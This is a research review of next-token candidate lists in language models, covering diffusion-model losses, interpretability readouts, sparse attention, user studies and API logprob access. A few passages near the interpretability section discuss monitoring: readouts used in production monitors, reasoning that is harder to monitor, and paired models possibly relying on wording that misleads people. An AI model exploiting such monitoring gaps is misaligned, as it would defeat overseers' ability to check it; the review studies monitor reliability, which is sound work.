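Most language models write one token at a time, so each new list depends on the previous choice. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks, predict a distribution for every blank at once, fill in several, and repeat until none are left. The choice of one token in a pass does not affect the others filled in that pass. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) defines a fork in such a model as a token whose value and the final outcome nearly determine each other. Since the model can fill positions in any order,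 it may fill in the answer first, which then nearly determines the token at the fork.

*Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin, 2026) gives a small example with two blanks and three valid completions: "I am", "he is" and "she is". Suppose the first has a probability of 40% and the others 30% each. A perfectly trained model then predicts "I", "he" or "she" for the first blank and "am" (40%) or "is" (60%) for the second. Both lists contain every correct token and no others. Yet if the model draws the two tokens separately, it writes "I is", "he am" or "she am" 48% of the time. Taking the most probable token in each position gives "I is".

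The usual training loss causes this, because cross-entropy rewards the model for matching the frequencies at each position separately. Gushchin and colleagues instead compute the loss from P, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to all the missing tokens:

loss = (1 − Pᵃ) / a

The number a sets how strongly the loss favors complete, consistent sequences (they write it as α, but it has nothing to do with entmax). As a approaches zero, the loss becomes cross-entropy. In the example, three possible predictions have these average losses:

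| Prediction | Invalid output | Cross-entropy | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match each position's frequencies | 48% | 1.76 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| "he" or "she" equally, then "is" | 0% | infinite | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Always "I am" | 0% | infinite | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Cross-entropy favors the first prediction, despite its invalid output. At a = 0.5, the best option keeps "he is" and "she is" and drops "I am", and at a = 1 it keeps only "I am". Gushchin and colleagues proved that there is always a value of a that preserves several completions and excludes invalid ones if the completions fall into groups that share no tokens at any position, and if all combinations within a group are valid. Real text seldom meets these conditions, and the researchers give a counterexample where they fail. The proof also assumes that the model can output any probabilities, including zero, which a softmax layer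 can only approach.

With this kind of exclusion, a plausible word can get zero probability. At a = 0.5, the model drops "I", the most common first word, because it does not combine with the words that the model kept.

The loss does help models that fill many blanks at once. Gushchin and colleagues trained versions of one model that differed only in the loss and tested them on 1,319 school math problems. With four passes per solution, the model trained with a strong setting of the new loss solved 34.6%, compared with 8.1% for a weak setting close to cross-entropy. Models trained with the same kind of loss applied to each token separately solved at most 19.9%, so much of the gain came from treating the sequence as a whole. With sixteen passes, the models with the strong and weak settings both solved 40.6%, and one with an intermediate setting solved 49.2%. With more passes, the model can base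 more of its choices on earlier ones, which leaves fewer bad combinations for the loss to prevent.

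## Measurements inside the model: whether the list matches its computation

A list can contain the right token and still bear little relation to how the model arrived at it. To check, researchers have to look at the layers before the output head. Nobody appears to have done this for a language model with a sparse output layer. But such a layer replaces only the last step, so findings about the earlier layers of other models are still relevant.

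### Reading the layers before the output

A transformer passes each token's hidden state through a stack of layers (26 in Google's small Gemma 2 2B). Each layer adds to the state, partly by using attention to copy in information from earlier tokens. The output head receives only the result of the last layer.

The quickest way to read an earlier layer is the logit lens, which applies the output head to that layer's hidden state as though it were the final one. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, as an output distribution does. But earlier layers may store information in a different form from the final layer, so some readings are noise. Fitted variants first translate the state into the final layer's form. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does this by estimating how small changes in a layer's state affect the final state, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026),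 in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the states into clusters, fits a translation to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.

Finding a word in an earlier layer doesn't show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone could probably decode its future outputs from its hidden states, but the model would need no plan to produce them. A stronger test is to change the hidden state while the model is writing and see whether the output changes as predicted.

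In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined decoding with this kind of intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a substitute network that uses 30 million "features" to imitate the model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as rabbits. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of other features and the final scores. These traces describe the substitute, so the researchers then tested their hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself.

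A newer method describes a hidden state in sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of Claude writes the description and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from it. Nobody knows what the correct description would be, so Anthropic judges a description by how closely the rebuilt state matches the original.

### Line endings chosen in advance

In their best-known experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

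At that step, a list of next tokens would have contained words that could begin the line, such as "His". It presumably would not have included either of the two candidates for the end of the line that were active inside the model.

Intervening on these features changed how Claude ended the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", the probability of "green" rose if they made the change at the line break, but not at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time.

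The features also shaped the middle of the line. The "rabbit" feature activated other features that usually precede a comparison, which led to the word "like". In one of the published successes, the researchers activated "rabbit" but the line ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. Such an option doesn't correspond neatly to any one entry on a list of tokens.

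Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude had improvised the others or their tools had missed the plan. Across all kinds of prompts, their tracing method gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. The poem is good evidence that a model can represent options that are absent from the list, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

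### Rhymes in other models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that works on any open model. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token while the model wrote. This changed the rhyme of the second line in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It could also change the words leading up to the rhyme. Steered towards "-ight", Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" where it had written "where true joy will sing".

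The change worked in every model when made at the last word of the first line. When made at the line break, where Claude's plan was, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar difference among Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could decode the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time, and five attention heads (which copy information between tokens) accounted for most of the effect. In the other models, the replacement had almost no effect. Decoding alone would have suggested that they all planned the rhyme at the line break.

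Those other models relied on the last word of the first line, which is already in the text. A model can look back at that word when it needs a rhyme, without having chosen an ending in advance. Hanna and Ameisen traced such a process in Qwen3. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line direct attention to the end of the first, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from there.

Researchers disagree about whether the words before the rhyme lead towards it. Hanna and Ameisen steered their larger Qwen3 models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words the steered models wrote before it made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model finish the second line again. It returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the remaining words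 led towards it.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a large effect in two smaller models. Activating a feature for "around" in Gemma 2 2B raised that word's probability from about one in 20 million to 46%, but only at the last token before the rhyme. Activating it at the line break had no effect. At the position where it worked, the rhyme was already the next token and could have appeared on an ordinary list.

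Planning is also more useful in poems than in most text. Ma and Rui tried to decode upcoming tokens from hidden states in ordinary passages. They did no better than guessing from word frequencies when the token was eight positions ahead, which is the average distance from the line break to the rhyme in their couplets.

### The noun behind "a" or "an"

The evidence for planning over one or two words is broader. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token should be "an", because the noun will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" already active at that point in Qwen3 14B. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five greatly improved the choice in cases the models had got wrong.

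The interventions had almost no effect where "a" was correct. "A" is the more common word, and the smallest Qwen3 models wrote it every time. If "a" is at the top of a list, the model may have represented a particular noun, or it may be following the usual pattern.

Maar and colleagues got similar results with questions whose answers begin with "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering the model towards a different noun at the question mark changed how often it used each article. A list containing "a" and "an" would have accurately recorded the choice of article but omitted the noun that influenced it.

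### Options that disappear before the output

Some representations affect the answer without being candidates for the next token. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Texas was a step in the calculation, and a perfect list of possible answers would not need to include it.

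Another example is closer to a suppressed option. Claude completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features that add 4 and 5 push towards the output "9", but other features detect the remaining multiplication and cause the model to use 9 as an intermediate result. A sparse list containing only "27" would describe the output correctly but omit the competing "9".

Jacopin used the logit lens to track rhyme words through two models. In Gemma 2 2B, the words appeared in the middle layers and remained until the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appeared in layers 11 to 14 but disappeared in layer 15, the last layer. Llama rhymes unreliably, although artificially activating its rhyme features could make it produce a chosen word with about 78% probability. Jacopin suggests that it has too few layers to commit to a rhyme, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on only two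 models. The logit lens also doesn't show why the words disappeared. Later layers may have suppressed them, or the words may have had little influence to begin with.

A word with zero output probability at one step could still affect later text through the hidden state that represents it. When a transformer processes later tokens, its attention uses the hidden states of earlier tokens, not the output probabilities computed from them.

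### Sparse attention as a test of interpretability

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sparsity makes a model easier to interpret, but in attention rather than outputs. The paper examined the common assumption that attention with many exact zeros identifies the few input words that matter.

The researchers trained LSTMs and small transformers to sort film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup messages by topic. Some models used softmax attention and others used sparse attention. They estimated each word's importance in two ways: by how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in the word's numerical representation, and by how much it changed when they removed the word. They then compared these estimates with the attention weights.

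Attention in these models selects internal states, and each state mixes information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale from 0, where a state depends on one word, to 1, where it depends equally on all of them. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention usually lowered them only slightly.

For IMDb film reviews, the correlations between attention and importance, using the first estimate, were:

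| Model and attention rule | Importance of internal states | Importance of input words |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention was a better guide to which internal states mattered, but a worse one to which input words mattered. The result for words was less consistent elsewhere. Across both kinds of model, three data sets and two measures of importance, sparsity lowered the correlation between attention and the importance of input words in seven of twelve comparisons and raised it in five. This supports the paper's main conclusion that there is no good evidence that sparse attention is more interpretable. There is weaker support for its further suggestion that sparsity may make interpretation harder.

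Later work makes a different case for sparse attention, which is that it makes a model's computation easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes an existing model's attention sparse without worsening its predictions. Much of the computation for a given task then takes place in a small number of attention heads and connections. The paper warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also lists this kind of training among the ways to make attention patterns interpretable. Neither point contradicts Meister and colleagues, because a network can have fewer connections to trace while its internal states still mix many words.

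### Explanations that a second party can use

Meister and colleagues cite one result that favors sparsity. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) judged an explanation by whether a person or a simple program could use it to recover the model's prediction. A classifier labels a text, an explainer selects some of the words, and the person or program guesses the classifier's label from those words alone. The explanation succeeds if the guess matches that label, whether or not the label is correct.

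When the second party was a program, sparse attention often scored slightly better than softmax. However, Treviso and Martins caution that scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and the sparse versions were separate classifiers.

The tests with people showed no clear advantage in letting the zeros determine the length of the explanation. Two annotators guessed labels for 200 film reviews from shuffled words. Their guesses matched the classifier 89% of the time when they saw the five words with the most softmax attention, 88% when they saw every word with nonzero sparsemax attention (about 13 on average), and 87% when they saw every word with nonzero 1.5-entmax attention (27 on average).

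The program did better with more words up to a point, then did worse. An explanation that consists of the entire text reveals nothing about how the classifier behaves.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a program together to communicate as well as possible. For film reviews, people needed fewer than three words to match the classifier 97% of the time. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the program succeeded 94% of the time and people only 58%. The explainer had apparently learned to choose words that were much more useful to the program than to human readers.

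These experiments apply only partly to output lists. The main problem that Meister and colleagues found doesn't arise, because each entry on an output list is a definite token, while attention weights apply to internal states that mix several words. Recovering the prediction from an output list would be too easy a test, because the prediction is on the list. In a fairer test, people would predict something the list doesn't show, such as the model's eventual answer or its response to a slightly different prompt. The finding that long explanations can be less useful is more directly relevant, since the lists from sparse models of open-ended text can contain thousands of tokens.

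### What the list guarantees

When the software samples directly from a sparse list, a reader can see the options for the next token without labeling a feature, fitting a lens or relying on another model's description. The list can't be unfaithful about the next token in the way an explanation can, because it is part of the process that produces the token.

Internal readouts come with no such guarantee. The traces by Lindsey and colleagues describe a substitute network, with extra terms for whatever it fails to reproduce. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they leave out how the model computes those patterns.

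The list doesn't show which later words the model has already represented, which intermediate results it used, or why the listed tokens scored well. At most, the evidence supports treating the list as a complete record of the options for the next token, but an unreliable guide to the computation behind them.

### How reliable internal readouts are now

Internal readouts can reveal some of what the list leaves out, and Anthropic already uses them in practical work. Natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

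The same update, published in December, describes a shift from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the autoencoders, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tool reads. It recommends independent checks even when the same theme keeps appearing. The test of rebuilding the hidden state may not catch every error, because two models trained together could come to rely on wording that misleads people, much as Treviso and Martins' explainer did on its second task.

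A readout can also miss something that the model represents. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, stresses that the J-lens's findings are only meant to approximate the model's own representations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers disrupted a model's representation of the fact that a text was in Spanish. The model could no longer explicitly report this fact or reason flexibly with it, but it still processed the Spanish automatically. It therefore seems to have also represented the fact in a way that the intervention didn't reach.

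Better readouts are becoming more important because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model works out an answer before it writes anything, the lists of next tokens contain no record of the steps, whether or not the output layer is sparse.

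## User studies: whether seeing alternatives helps people

A list of possible next tokens could help a model's users even if it reveals little about the network's computation. It might point a programmer to a mistake or show a reader that an answer could easily have come out differently. Researchers have tested several displays of this kind on people, though apparently never with a language model that has a sparse output layer. The displays helped mostly when the items they showed matched what the person was trying to find out.

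### Improbable tokens in code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large US technology company to correct code that Codex, an OpenAI model, had written for three short exercises. The code for each exercise contained mistakes. Each programmer did one exercise with plain code, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned the displays to exercises.

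The highlights for likely edits were based on corrections that nine other programmers had already made to the same code, with six programmers per exercise. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. In the other display, they highlighted tokens with a probability below 69.4%, a threshold that made the two displays cover almost the same number of characters.

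| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no significant benefit over plain code on any measure. Highlighting likely edits made programmers significantly faster than highlighting improbable tokens, but the gain over plain code was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden part of the effect, since 70% of programmers reached the limit with plain code or highlighted improbable tokens, compared with 44% with highlighted likely edits.

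The two signals differ because a next-token probability measures how predictable a token is from the text around it, not whether it is right. The probability is low where many tokens would work, such as at the name of a new variable, and it can be high for a mistake that fits the code before it. In an exercise on writing numbers in base 7, programmers could pass all the tests by deleting one stray "0". The edit highlights marked only that "0", while the probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In another exercise, Codex wrote something close to Ruby when the task called for Python. The probability highlights missed the word "end", which is not a Python keyword, presumably because "end" is predictable after several lines of Ruby.

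A candidate list would have the same two weaknesses. It could be long at a variable name that needs no correction, and it could contain only "end" where the code was wrong. A sparse output layer would not help, because it also learns what usually follows the text so far.

The edit highlights were a best case because they came from corrections to the same code. They influenced what people changed. Programmers left the tokens chosen for edit highlighting unchanged 53.5% of the time without highlights and 35.3% of the time with them. For improbable tokens, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%. But highlights cannot mark missing code. In the base 7 exercise, two or three people in each condition overlooked a special case that the tests did not cover, and those with edit highlights submitted the faulty code soonest.

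In interviews afterwards, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the programmers a design in which hovering over a highlighted token would bring up alternatives to it. This is the closest any of these studies came to a list of next tokens, and the programmers saw little use for it. Changing one token by hand is easy, and one of them said that typing a missing colon would be quicker than opening a menu. The programmers would have preferred alternatives for whole lines or blocks of code, and they disliked seeing exact probabilities. However, they were responding to pictures of the design, and their aim was to fix code rather than to understand what a model might do.

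### Word ranks as a sign of machine-written text

Token probabilities are more useful for judging how a text was produced. In 2019 Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush published GLTR, a tool for spotting machine-written text. It runs a text through a language model and colors each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Generation software of the time strongly favored high-ranked words, so machine-written text was mostly green and yellow, while human writing had more red and purple.

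Coloring each word by its rank in a model's predictions raised untrained people's rate of detecting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. A word's rank is direct evidence about whether a model chose it, but only weak evidence about whether a line of code works. The result may not hold for 2026 models. It also concerns words already on the page, so it doesn't show that people benefit from seeing what else the model could have written.

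### Ten answers instead of one

A single token may be too small to mean much. Showing several complete answers avoids this problem. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested this approach with 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person received one of four questions and saw GPT-4's responses in three formats: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages in matching colors. After each format, they completed questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how humanlike it seemed.

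The form of the display had no statistically significant effect on answers to any of the questionnaires, though with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study does not show that a single response leads to undue trust, although *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence for this.

The interviews suggest that people draw different conclusions from the same variation. Several used agreement between the answers to check their accuracy. One participant who always got the same main answer said they "wouldn't even check Google". One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought differing answers showed how knowledgeable it was, and two said the variety made it seem more human.

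Trusting the majority would have been a mistake with the logic puzzle, which asks which of three people has an elder brother. Only Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira is the eldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so the right answer is Clarissa. But of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues published as an example, eight named Keira first. A list of first tokens would probably have been just as misleading, with "Keira" at the top. Newer models are much better at such puzzles, but agreement between answers will mislead people wherever a model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

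### Trees and graphs of possible texts

Ten answers take much longer to read than one, so some tools merge the parts the answers share. generAItor, which Spinner and colleagues presented in 2024, shows beam search candidates as a tree, so users can see where they split and explore other branches. Its developers used it to look for gender bias and ran a qualitative user study. Such a study can suggest uses for a tree, but it doesn't measure whether the tree helps people judge a model more accurately.

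Reif and colleagues measured whether seeing alternatives helps people, using a related display called GROVE. It samples many complete outputs and draws each as a path through a single graph. Words with similar meanings and contexts share a node, and more common words get larger nodes. Merging words also creates paths that join the start of one output to the end of another, a combination the model never produced. To keep people from mistaking these for real outputs, GROVE draws each real output as a continuous line.

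Three online studies compared the graph with a plain scrolling list of the same outputs, and every participant used both displays. The outputs were descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game.

| Task | Participants | Included in the comparison | More accurate display | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 47 | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
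| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 | 26 | List | 5.7 points |
| Find differences between two prompts, with 20 outputs each | 40 | 40 | List | 10 points |

The first task used two sets of outputs from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the researchers treated the higher-temperature set as the more varied one. People were about 11 seconds faster per question with the graph, though this difference was just short of significance. The other two tasks asked for details that are easier to find by reading the outputs, such as which name appeared most often or which prompt had probably produced a certain sentence. The second result is the least certain, because the comparison leaves out 18 of the 44 participants, who did not complete the task with both displays.

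In all three studies, participants favored the graph for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, but in two of the studies they answered more accurately with the list. Researchers therefore can't establish that a display helps just by asking users whether they like it. About 80% of the comments on a combined display of graph and list were positive, but none of the studies measured how accurately people used it.

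Everyone in these experiments saw many outputs, so the results show which display of alternatives works better for each task, but not whether seeing alternatives is better than seeing one answer. They also suggest that a list of next tokens would need a specific purpose, because a display that helps someone notice the same invented name across a model's outputs may be a poor way to find out what those outputs contain about that name.

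### Lists whose length signals uncertainty

The best evidence that a list can help comes from classification, where each item is a complete answer and only one is right. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial with 450 people and three tasks. People named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

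For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal list, which varies in length and contains the right label at a chosen rate. The researchers set that rate to match how often the top three contained the right label, about 92% to 98% depending on the task. They told participants the rate but hid the model's probabilities and its ranking of the labels. Any advantage of the conformal list over the top three therefore could not come from including the right label more often or from showing probabilities.

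People were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with top-three lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with top-three lists. People were significantly more accurate with top-three lists than with no help in two of the tasks. Neither kind of list consistently saved time.

The conformal lists were also shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 labels, so the trial cannot fully separate the benefit of a short list from the benefit of a length that signals uncertainty. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the lists from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77 while aiming for the same coverage, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions on lists of the same length, but the longer version had fewer single-label lists, which had helped people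 most compared with having no list. So the main advantage of a variable-length list may be that it shows when the model has no serious alternative.

People who saw a list were not always more accurate than the model. For emotions, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, more often than people were with either list.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found less consistent benefits in a harder task. They recruited 600 people to label photographs with 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, and the others saw the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal list. Some photographs were ordinary, while others had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. On easy photographs, conformal lists were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. The results for hard, altered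 photographs were:

| Display | Right label shown (conformal lists averaging 30 labels) | People correct | Right label shown (conformal lists averaging 91 labels) | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

In the second group of photographs, the top ten usually omitted the right label, and people who saw them did much worse than people with no help. The conformal lists nearly always contained the right label, but at 91 labels they helped no more than showing nothing. A list can therefore do harm if it omits the right label, or be too long to help even if it includes it. But each group had only ten photographs, so a few unusual pictures could have affected the results. The top-label and top-ten displays also included probabilities,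 which the conformal lists did not, so the displays differed in more than the labels they listed.

On hard but unaltered photographs, people shown conformal lists were right 74.2% of the time when the lists averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51. This comparison can't show that the longer lists caused more errors, because the model gives longer lists for photographs that are harder for it to classify, and those may be harder for people too.

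In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez showed people the same photographs with category lists of different lengths. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 photographs into 16 categories. Except on very easy photographs, people were more likely to choose correctly from a shorter list. This supports the idea that extra options make a choice harder even when the right one is still available.

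They also found that participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could select "Other" and give a different label. But people who must choose from a list that lacks the right label will be wrong, even if they would have known the answer without help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes a way to limit how often this happens and finds a trade-off between avoiding such harm and raising average accuracy.

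When people are free to ignore the list, it is less clear how they should use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use is underdefined. The guarantee gives the average rate at which lists contain the right label, but doesn't determine how someone should choose between the labels or combine them with their own knowledge.

These results apply only partly to next tokens. Each label on a classifier's list is a rival answer, so a list with one label leaves only one answer, but several answers may still be possible when there is only one next token. People in the labeling studies also had to choose an item, while someone reading a model's output usually doesn't choose its next token. The closest match is the auto-completion tool proposed for translators, who would choose between the suggested words.

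### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether exact zeros help people, researchers would have to change the list without changing anything else. They could start with one pretrained model and fine-tune two copies on the same data, one with the entmax loss and one with cross-entropy, as was done with GPT-2 in 2020. If the two copies were about equally accurate, the researchers could show people the same texts in the same interface, with one of three lists at each step:

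- a learned list, with every token that has a nonzero probability in the entmax copy
- a truncated list, with the tokens that nucleus sampling keeps from the softmax copy
- a fixed list of the softmax copy's top five tokens

A fourth group would see no list. All the lists would need the same layout, and either all or none of them should show probabilities, to avoid the problem in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

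The researchers should set the nucleus cut-off so that, on held-out text, the truncated list contains the actual next token as often as the learned list does. Otherwise, one list might do better only because it leaves out the actual token less often. They should not adjust the learned list's temperature to match the two, since that would replace the cut-off they want to test. The lists could still differ in length, so the researchers should add a second truncated list with the same average length as the learned one to check whether any advantage came from being shorter.

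If the learned and truncated lists both beat the top five, the likely reason would be their varying length, and developers could get that benefit by truncating the output of an ordinary softmax model. The results would favor a sparse output layer only if the learned list also beat the truncated ones. That advantage would have to come from which tokens the learned list keeps, because truncation also excludes tokens completely.

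Translation would be a practical place to start, because learned lists averaged about 16 tokens there, compared with more than 2,500 on Wikipedia articles. Where the learned list has one entry, as throughout "the tree of life", a fixed top five would add four tokens that the sparse model could not produce. If single-entry lists help readers of text as much as they helped people in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, a difference between learned lists and a fixed top five should appear at these steps. Researchers should pick steps at random, rather than for their sensible-looking lists, and report results separately for steps with one candidate and steps with many.

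The task should match the benefit researchers want to test. To test auto-completion, they could measure how fast translators work and have the translations rated by reviewers who don't know which list the translator saw. To test whether a list helps people understand the model, they could ask participants to predict whether the finished translation will contain an error, or how it would change if one word of the original were different.

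Such a study would probably need to be large, because the learned and truncated lists would often be nearly the same. If a separate group used each list, the study would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. With groups of 50, as in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, a study can reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation. Fewer people would be needed if each person used every list, as long as the texts and the order of the lists varied between people.

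## Auditing deployed models: what can be seen and what can be ruled out

Outside auditors, such as academics, regulators or business customers, may want to know whether a deployed model could ever produce a certain output, or whether it treats some groups worse than others. Next-token probabilities help answer both questions, but OpenAI doesn't return them for its most capable GPT-6 models, and Google appears to have withdrawn them for Gemini 3.

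### What OpenAI and Google return

Outsiders usually reach a closed model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive answers. Some APIs can also return log probabilities, or "logprobs", the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. A logprob of −13.8 means a probability of about one in a million.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference as of October 2026, says developers can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide as of November 2026, tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so auditors cannot get probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it.

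An auditor who turns off reasoning to get the probabilities is testing a different configuration from the one most people use. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at "medium" effort by default, and it may answer differently when it doesn't reason first.

Permitted requests can fail too. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the probability of the chosen token, but 5.2 and 5.4 produced server errors when a user asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while its mini version still failed.

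Google used to offer much the same access. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per step. Users then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that such requests had suddenly stopped working for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another developer asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. A reply on Google's forum said the change was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

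Google's documentation is less clear. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still described the option to return logprobs, but its Gemini 4 migration guide didn't mention them as of December 2026. Anthropic's Claude API had no such option in 2025.

| Model | Alternatives per step | Can the user set truncation? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | no |
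| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | up to 20, with reasoning off | yes, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up to 20 | top-p only |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | none, according to the forum reply | no |
| Gemini 4 | not documented in the migration guide | no |
| Open-weight model on the auditor's own computers | whole vocabulary | yes |

Providers have a commercial reason to limit access to output probabilities, which reveal facts about a model that its text does not and make the model easier for competitors to imitate.

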